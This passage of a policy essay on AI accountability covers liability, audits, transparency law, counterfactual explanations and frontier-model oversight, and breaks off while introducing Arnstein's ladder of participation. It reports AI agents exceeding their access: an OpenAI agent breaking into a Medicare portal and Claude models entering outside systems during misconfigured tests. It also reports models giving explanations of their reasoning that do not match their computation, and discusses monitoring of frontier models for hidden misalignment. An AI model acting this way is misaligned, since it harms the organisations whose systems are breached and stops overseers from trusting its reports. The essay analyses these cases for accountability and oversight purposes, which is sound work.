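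The legal standard and the consequences for OpenAI were even weaker. Several Australian experts called for a prosecution. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. Hacking offences generally require that a person intended to gain access without permission, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI did.

On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The government also accepted the review's 18 recommendations, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if it was responsible for a model that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors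 could win a conviction without showing that anyone had intended the break-in.

### The responsibility gap

The proposed offence addresses a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. He argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually can. But a learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour through experience, so neither of them can predict what it will do. Blaming them would be unfair, and there would be no point in blaming the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for some harms.

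One reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act. A dog's owner can't predict which visitor the dog will bite, but knows that dogs bite. OpenAI may not have expected an agent to hack a Medicare portal while researching medical spending, but according to the Australian review, incidents of this nature "were warnings months ago", so the general danger was foreseeable.

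Bryson and Theodorou reply that unpredictability is partly a design choice. Developers can decide which parts of a system learn and what it can access, and a program built to learn chess has no access to the power switch. That example doesn't fit a frontier agent well, because the agent comes with general tools and finds its own route to a goal, but developers can still decide what it has access to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests, so they were connected to the open internet. Courts have long known how to judge ordinary human mistakes of this kind.

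Bryson and Theodorou also compare AI with a shell company, which separates the people who decide what a firm does from those who would suffer if it did wrong. Letting developers use "the system learned it" as a defence would create the same separation and reward companies for building systems they don't understand.

Another reply is that someone can accept responsibility in advance, as Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed for autonomous weapons in 2015. A person of sufficiently high rank would agree to answer for whatever the machine did, and the military could not use it without such a person. Matthias worried that blame would fall on people who had no control, but someone who freely takes on a known risk can hardly call the blame unfair. In the benefits office, the head would accept responsibility for every wrongful refusal before switching the agent on.

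One objection is that the signature would make a scapegoat of whoever was least able to refuse. The office could address this by accepting a signature only from someone with the power to suspend the agent. A deeper objection is that a signature can't make anyone morally guilty of something they did not do. That is probably right, but the tenant can still receive her rent support and compensation, and the office can correct its agent, without anyone deserving blame. Only a serious punishment requires a guilty party, and under the "failure to prevent" offence, the company's guilt depends on what it did beforehand.

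A small gap in responsibility remains when an AI system causes harm even though everyone took reasonable care. Nobody deserves punishment in that case, just as nobody does when an unforeseeable flood destroys a well-built bridge, but the law can still decide who pays for the damage.

### What each instrument can do

Governments and companies use several instruments to make someone answer for AI, and each has a characteristic weakness.

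| Instrument | When it applies | Who judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before use | Usually the organisation itself | Covers only the harms its authors thought of |
| Internal audit | During development and use | The organisation's own staff | Managers can limit or ignore it |
| Outside audit | At set intervals | An independent body | Depends on access and a clear standard |
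| Incident reporting | After a harm or near miss | Usually a regulator | Depends on someone noticing and reporting |
| Liability | After a harm | A court | Victims must know what happened, prove it and afford to sue |

The AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and this duty will apply to the benefits office from December 2027. In its assessment, the office might well predict that the agent will misread handwriting, but it is unlikely to foresee that a software update will make the agent overlook letters from one hospital, so it also needs checks while the system runs.

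Anthropic's four incidents show how an internal check can fail even when a company is trying. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests and found three of the incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Preparing to show its records to an outsider had improved the company's own audit before METR examined anything.

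Incident reporting also depends on companies looking for incidents. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before its email. It would not have shortened the weeks that passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. A law that punishes companies only for failing to report incidents they know about gives them a reason not to look, so it should also require them to monitor their agents.

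Heavy penalties also have drawbacks. Cranefield and Oren cite research showing that people who expect to be held accountable become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. An engineer who fears dismissal may also keep quiet about a near miss. Aviation regulators address this by protecting pilots from some penalties if they report their own mistakes. AI regulators could offer similar protection while punishing concealment severely.

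Britain currently relies mostly on the goodwill of AI companies. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. Companies have no general duty to report AI incidents, nobody independently verifies their safety claims, and provisions for liability and redress are inadequate. The committee thought that no single approach would be enough and suggested combining five, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

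### New York's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or screens job applicants. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software.

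For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The law applies only where software substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether that is so. An employer without a report might use no such software, might read the law narrowly, or might be breaking it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell which explanation is true.

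Employers also had a reason not to publish their ratios. A published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, whereas the fine for a first violation is at most $500, though fines can add up if violations continue.

Enforcement did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received two complaints about hiring software in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so a system that waits for their complaints will miss most violations. The bias audits may have been sound, but the city let employers decide whether they had to answer and hardly checked those decisions.

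### Who pays under EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless.

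It is hard to prove that an AI system was defective or that the defect caused the harm, so courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect or a causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider its ability to keep learning after sale.

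In effect, a company that sells a learning system accepts responsibility for it in advance. The directive still allows makers to escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer could use it to revive Matthias's argument, claiming that nobody could have known what its model would learn to do. Courts will have to decide whether ignorance of a particular failure is enough for this defence when the general risk is well known.

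The tenant will probably get little from the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a purely financial loss such as missing rent support. If the eviction made her ill, she might have a claim against the supplier. She needs the tribunal or national law on the liability of public bodies to recover the rent support. She could also seek compensation from the office under the GDPR if the refusal was an unlawful automated decision.

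In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault against organisations that use AI as well as those that make it. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

A European victim of something like the Medicare breach would also have to seek compensation under other rules, because only individuals can claim under the product rules and OpenAI had not put its internal agent on the market.

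### Auditing frontier companies

Compensation would come too late after a catastrophe, and there might be no one left to pay it. Companies and governments therefore rely more on audits of frontier models. METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most detailed public examples.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

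METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

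METR's agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because it rests on what the model can't yet do, so it won't hold when a more capable model arrives. The finding about monitoring also shows why outside access is useful, since no one could have reached it from the public report alone.

#### Access and the right to publish

For its October review, METR worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact or veto the review. METR reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change. That is to the company's credit, but the public learns of a veto only if someone discloses it, so people can't judge from published reviews how a company treats the ones it dislikes most.

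The terms have since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of 15 July. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

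Companies resist full access partly because their models and data are valuable secrets. Cryptography may reduce the conflict. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, build an auditing framework on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The company writes the computation as a circuit C and proves that it knows a secret w for which

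C(x, w) = y

where x is a public input and y the public output. In the benefits office, w could be the supplier's model, x the tenant's file and y the refusal. The tribunal could then confirm that the approved model, and no other, had produced the refusal, without seeing the model.

Such a proof would not show that the refusal was correct or rule out a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Scaramuzza and colleagues point to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently in emissions tests than on the road. Proofs also take a lot of computation, and the researchers think full proofs are better suited to on-demand audits than to continuous checking.

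#### An audit against what standard?

Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an audit as a structured check of conduct against standards set beforehand. Such standards barely exist for catastrophic risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control, and companies seldom make claims about risk precise enough for an outsider to verify.

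Cranefield and Oren describe two old traditions that help explain the difficulty. The steward of an estate showed his books to an auditor, who checked them against clear rules. Elected officials in Athens had to justify their conduct to an assembly ten times a year and win its confidence, because people could reasonably disagree about what good conduct was. Frontier companies promise something like the steward's audit. METR can currently deliver something closer to expert testimony for an assembly, which is valuable as long as nobody treats it as certification.

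The company also controls much of the standard it is judged by. Anthropic set the threshold that METR thinks its models may have crossed, and the August report includes changes to its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. There may have been good reasons for the changes, but people would have little faith in an assessment if the company being assessed could revise the standard between reviews.

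#### Who pays, and what follows a bad finding

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid offending it. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators therefore bar them from holding equity in a company they evaluate or depending on it financially or operationally. METR raises donations, and by 2025 it had said it took no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it had accepted free model access and computing credits. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

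METR's ties to AI companies are social as well as financial. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

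METR's later reviews weaken the first complaint, because a captured auditor would be unlikely to have told the public that the company's monitoring looked worse than the company had claimed. The complaint about authority still holds. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have state authority to restrict what a bank does. METR can only publish an unfavourable finding and hope that customers, investors or legislators act on it.

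Outside auditing will soon spread to more companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

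The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Because the Accord is voluntary, a company that receives a bad report can dispute it, replace the auditor or do nothing, unless another law applies. Australia's plan is stronger on this point because its regulator could penalise a company for refusing independent checks. The British committee identified the same weakness in the UK, where a company's voluntary cooperation with the government's AI Security Institute does not guarantee action when the two disagree about safety.

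A regulator could fix several of these problems by charging every frontier company a fee, choosing the auditors itself and publishing their conclusions. It would also need the power to order a pause, and enough experts to know when to use it. Finding independent experts may be the hardest part, because many people qualified to audit a frontier company have worked for one or have friends who do.

### When many agents act together

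An agent can contribute to a harm that no audit of that agent would reveal. Suppose a hospital's agent summarises the tenant's five-day stay as "outpatient treatment". A fraud-checking agent detects that this contradicts her form and flags the claim, and the benefits agent refuses it because of the flag. The last two agents work as their makers intended, and the hospital's agent makes an error that would be harmless in most other settings.

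Small error rates also add up. If five agents handle each claim and each independently makes a mistake on 1% of claims, about 95.1% of claims (0.99⁵) will have no mistakes. Of 10,000 claims, about 490 would contain at least one mistake, although each agent's supplier could truthfully report 99% accuracy. If the agents all run on the same frontier model, their mistakes won't be independent. Fewer claims might then contain a mistake, but one agent would be less likely to catch another's.

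Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part in accountability. An agent would decide what records to keep in case it was later asked for an account, explain its conduct to other agents or people, and demand explanations from them. The benefits agent could ask the hospital's agent why a patient with "outpatient treatment" had spent five nights on a ward, and the error might be found before the refusal. They also expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it could be sanctioned for missing.

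Agents could plausibly handle much of the explaining and questioning. They sometimes give misleading accounts of their own reasoning, so people would have to check those accounts against logs that the agents can't alter. Sanctions are different, because training an agent to avoid a penalty is a way for its developer to control it. This may improve the agent's behaviour, but it gives the tenant no one to hold to account.

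With five suppliers, each can blame the other four, and the tenant cannot find out who is right. The fairest rule is to make the office answer to her for the whole chain of agents, because it connected them and is the only party she has dealt with. The office could then recover the cost from whichever supplier was at fault. If it expects to pay first, it will have good reason to demand usable logs before it signs the contracts, and to leave out any agent whose part in a refusal it could not explain.

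## What must be made visible, and to whom?

The office can use the logs to help recover its money from a supplier, but the tenant can't learn from them why she lost her rent support. Four kinds of fact about an AI system matter most, and they have different audiences.

| Fact | Who needs it | What they can do with it | Main legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is in use | People who deal with it or whom it affects | Ask for a person, or treat a message with caution | AI Act, Article 50 |
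| How its maker built it and how well it works | The organisation that uses it, regulators and researchers | Choose, test and supervise it | AI Act, Article 13 |
| Why it gave a particular result | The person affected, and any court that hears the case | Correct an error or appeal | GDPR, Article 15, and AI Act, Article 86 |
| What its maker knows about its risks | Governments, outside evaluators and the public | Prepare for a danger or oppose a release | California's SB 53 |

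### That AI is in use

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The maker of a chatbot must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Makers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect. Organisations must disclose any deepfakes they publish. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking their output.

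Under these rules, the tenant should know that the office's chatbot is a chatbot. The rules probably don't help her if she only posts a form, because she never interacts with the agent that reads it. The EU has postponed until December 2027 the separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Until then she depends on the GDPR, which requires organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions.

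Knowing that AI wrote a message doesn't necessarily change how people respond to it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw it labeled as written by AI, some as written by a human expert, and others with no label. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. In *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (2026), Kovalchuk argues that the Act's transparency duties can improve accountability but can't by themselves protect democracies from threats such as foreign interference.

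A notice is more useful to the tenant than to a reader of political messages, because she can act on it. If she knows that a machine refused her claim, she can ask for a person or invoke her right to an explanation.

### Registers of government algorithms

A notice informs one person at a time. Some governments also publish registers of the algorithms they use, so that journalists, legislators and campaigners can see the whole range and ask why an office needs a particular system.

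Where auditors have checked, these registers have been far from complete. The 70 government organisations surveyed for the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reported 433 AI systems, but only about 5% of them appeared in the national algorithm register. In Britain, central departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since early 2024, but parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office reported that 15 of 20 federal agencies had submitted AI inventories with missing or inaccurate information.

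The registers have probably grown since, but their length doesn't show how complete they are. The Dutch figure is the most informative of the three because the auditors compared the register with a separate count of systems. Without such a count, a journalist who finds no entry for the benefits office may wrongly conclude that officials decide every claim. New York's law on hiring software left outsiders with the same problem.

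The AI Act partly solves this problem. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed to abolish this duty and legislators refused. But the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt from the entry. The public will see who claims an exemption, but only the authorities can demand the reasoning.

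### How the maker built it

Article 13 of the AI Act is mainly meant to inform the benefits office, not the tenant. From 2 December 2027, the supplier of a high-risk system must provide instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail and how to interpret its output. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include how well the system performs for particular groups.

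The breakdown can matter more than the headline figure. Suppose the supplier reports 98% accuracy from a test in which 5% of the forms were handwritten. The agent got 99% of the typed forms right but only 79% of the handwritten ones:

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 79% = 98%

In the tenant's district, 40% of forms are handwritten:

0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 79% = 91%

Based on the headline figure, the office would expect 200 errors in 10,000 claims, but it would get 900. If it knew the two separate rates, it could work this out before buying and send handwritten forms to officials.

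Researchers and regulators need to know more about the frontier model underneath the agent, such as what data its developer trained it on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of an index that measures how much developers disclose. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model, 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover its release, use and effects. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on themselves, and the team compiled the other six from public sources, using an AI agent to find documents and checking its findings by hand.

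| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The 17-point fall after 2024 exaggerates the decline. The team replaced many indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that several became stricter. The team also scored four companies for the first time, all below average: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and xAI and Midjourney (14 each). Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The 2024 average may also have been unusually high, because companies could earn points by disclosing new facts in the reports they wrote for the Index.

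Some of the decline is real, though. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so for its 2025 model. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has. Stanford HAI, one of the institutes behind the Index, notes that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to demonstrate its model's abilities. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being able to solve new ones.

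DeepSeek and Alibaba did poorly even though they let anyone download their models. A downloaded model is a file of billions of numbers. An expert can run and probe it, but it doesn't reveal where the training data came from. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. One likely reason is that corporate customers can insist on answers before they sign a contract, while users of a free chatbot can't. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

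A high score doesn't mean a model is safe. A company earns a point for publishing its risk thresholds even if they are reckless, although publication lets critics challenge them. The Index also predates the EU's power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026. Those rules require developers to publish a summary of their training content, so the next edition should begin to show whether legal duties achieve more than voluntary reporting.

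AI developers could disclose some facts about training without revealing the data. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues that uses zero-knowledge proofs to check for copyrighted material in training data while keeping the data and the model secret. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated it on an image classifier and a recommendation system, both far smaller than a frontier model.

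### Why it gave this result

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision about them. The regulation has applied since 2018, but lawyers disagreed about whether the phrase meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the decision in the person's own case.

The CJEU answered much of that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found the customer's finances too weak. The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But the Court suggested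 that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result.

The Court also limited the trade secrecy defence that SCHUFA, the German credit agency, had used. A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically rule out access whenever business secrets are at stake.

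The tenant can rely on this judgment only if the refusal counts as an automated decision under Article 22. If an official really considered her case and used the agent's output as one piece of evidence, she needs a different right. The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) covers decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" from most high-risk systems, even when a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The office would then have to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

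It is unclear whether the tenant can use Article 86 today. The amending law postponed the parts of the AI Act that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them, but not Article 86, which is in another chapter and took effect on 2 August 2026. She could argue that benefits systems are already on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The office could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the definition applies in December 2027, and that systems already in use by public authorities at that point have until August 2030 to comply.

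Finding someone to enforce the right may also be hard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* names only eight member states that had told the Commission by the summer of 2026 which authority was their contact point for the Act, three of them provisionally. For now, a tenant who has a good case that the agent effectively decided her claim can rely more safely on the GDPR than on the Act.

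### A counterfactual explanation, worked through

The CJEU's suggestion resembles a method that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the result. Let x be the person's data, f(x) the score the system gives them and t the pass mark. The explanation is the alternative data x′ that makes the distance d(x, x′) as small as possible while still passing:

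f(x′) ≥ t

Suppose the benefits agent starts every claim at 100 points and grants those that end with at least 80. It deducts one point for every €20 of monthly income above €1,200 and two points for each day the form is late. The tenant has an income of €1,500, and her form was six days late:

100 − (300 ÷ 20) − (2 × 6) = 100 − 15 − 12 = 73

She is seven points short. With the same delay, her income would have to be €140 lower (7 × €20) for her to pass. The office could truthfully tell her, "Had your income been €1,360, your claim would have passed." With the same income, her form would have to arrive four days sooner, giving her 81 points. The office could also truthfully say, "Had your form been two days late instead of six, your claim would have passed."

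Which change is "smallest" depends on how the office measures distance, since euros and days have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that kind of data typically varies between people. If the typical variation is €200 for income and two days for lateness, the distances are:

- income: 140 ÷ 200 = 0.7
- lateness: 4 ÷ 2 = 2

Software that reports only the nearest counterfactual would therefore tell the tenant about her income.

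She learns from this that she missed the pass mark narrowly and that the office believes she earns more than €1,360. If she really earns €1,340 and the office counted a one-off payment as regular income, she can correct the record and win without seeing any code.

But the explanation leaves out both the hospital letter, which the agent overlooked, and the 12 points she lost for the late form. If the agent had excused her delay, she would have scored 85 and received her rent support. A search for counterfactuals would not find this error, because it varies only the data the system used, and the letter isn't part of that data. She might conclude that she earns too much and drop an appeal she would have won.

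The explanation also does not show whether the rule itself is fair or lawful. A tribunal deciding whether two points a day is a reasonable penalty needs the whole formula, and legislators need both the formula and the number of people who lose their claims because of it.

The office could avoid the worst of these problems by giving the tenant several counterfactuals, including one for each fact that counted against her, and a list of the documents the agent took into account. She would see at once that the hospital letter was missing from the list.

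An agent based on a frontier model may have no simple formula behind its decisions, but the office can still rerun the tenant's claim with a different income and see whether the decision changes. Because the agent's answers to the same claim can vary, the office should run each version perhaps twenty times and report how often it passed.

### Explanations that don't match the computation

It would be easier to ask the agent why it refused the claim, but its answer may not describe what it did. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the model's computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people,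 but had developed its own way of adding.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. They added hints to questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Companies have since replaced both models. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what frontier models do.

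An agent's letter to the tenant might therefore be clear and polite but give the wrong reason for refusing her claim. Such a letter would not satisfy the CJEU, which required an account of the principles a company had *actually* applied. The office can test the letter by changing the fact it cites. If the letter gives her income as the reason, but the agent still refuses the claim after the office lowers her income to €1,000, the letter is at best incomplete.

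Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford objected more broadly in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that people can see inside a system and still not understand how it behaves, because its behaviour also depends on the people and institutions around it. Disclosure may achieve nothing if those who receive it have no power to act. An organisation can also hide an important fact by releasing so many documents that nobody finds it. They recommended examining the whole system of people and machines, not only the algorithm.

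The overlooked hospital letters show why this is good advice. An expert could study the agent's code for weeks without noticing the problem, but a simple table of refusal rates would reveal it if the office refuses 60% of late claims that come with a letter from one hospital and 15% of those with letters from other hospitals. The argument against relying on transparency alone doesn't give the office a reason to keep its records closed, because somebody still has to publish or obtain these figures.

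### What the maker knows about its risks

People outside an AI company can learn a lot about a released model by testing it, but they can't test a model the company uses only internally. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly addresses this. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

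These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

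The state receives more than the public does. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering one. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

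The law defines critical incidents narrowly. For example, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal hurt nobody, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it under that provision. The law is therefore unlikely to reveal many of the smaller incidents that might warn people of a larger one.

SB 53 handles secrets better. A developer may remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe the kind of information it removed, justify the removal as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers at least know that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the developer had a good reason.

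### The case for withholding

Some information is dangerous in the wrong hands. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

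They did tell the public that the weaknesses are real, that there is no immediate threat, and that everyone should move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards based on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

The case for withholding the methods is strong. An attacker could use them before banks and hospitals had replaced their systems, whereas most people could not use them to protect themselves. Those people need the advice to switch, which the companies gave. But secrecy can only give temporary protection, because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and others may find them too. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States also do such research.

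Partial disclosure also causes problems. The US government had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, three days before the companies explained them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Because the statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, a hospital's engineers can't tell from it which of their systems to replace first. The public also has to trust the assurance that there is no immediate danger. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat. That helps, though the agency depended on what the US chose to share.

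The US government also has mixed interests. It wants to protect its own networks, but its intelligence agencies could use the same weaknesses to read other countries' communications. People everywhere rely on this cryptography, and most of their governments had no say in when they would find out about the weaknesses.

The companies have less reason to keep the dates of discovery secret than the methods. They say that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody outside can check this without the dates. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach is a reason to want that check. Exact dates might give a rival some idea of how hard the weaknesses were to find, but this concern will fade once important systems have switched. The companies could commit now to publishing the dates once that happens, and let an independent body check them in the meantime.

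None of these reasons would justify a supplier withholding the benefits agent's error rates. Publishing the rates would not help anyone attack the office, and tenants and the tribunal could use them to find wrongful refusals. Detailed fraud checks are a harder case, because a dishonest claimant could learn to evade them. The office could keep those checks from the public but show them to the tribunal, as the CJEU requires when a company claims trade secrecy.

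## What does public involvement consist of, and does it change decisions?

If the benefits office published its agent's error rates, tenants would know more but still couldn't make the office act on the figures. The office could go further and send out a questionnaire, hold a public meeting or give tenants seats on the board that buys its software. People call all of these "public involvement", but they give tenants very different amounts of power.

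### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) offers the best-known way to tell forms of public involvement apart. Its author, Sherry Arnstein, wrote about American programmes for poor city districts, in which officials often asked residents for their views and then carried on as planned. She defined participation as citizen power and arranged the practices she saw on a ladder with eight rungs.

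The two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation at all. Officials put residents on powerless committees to win their support, or treat their complaints as a condition to cure. The other six rungs fall into four levels:

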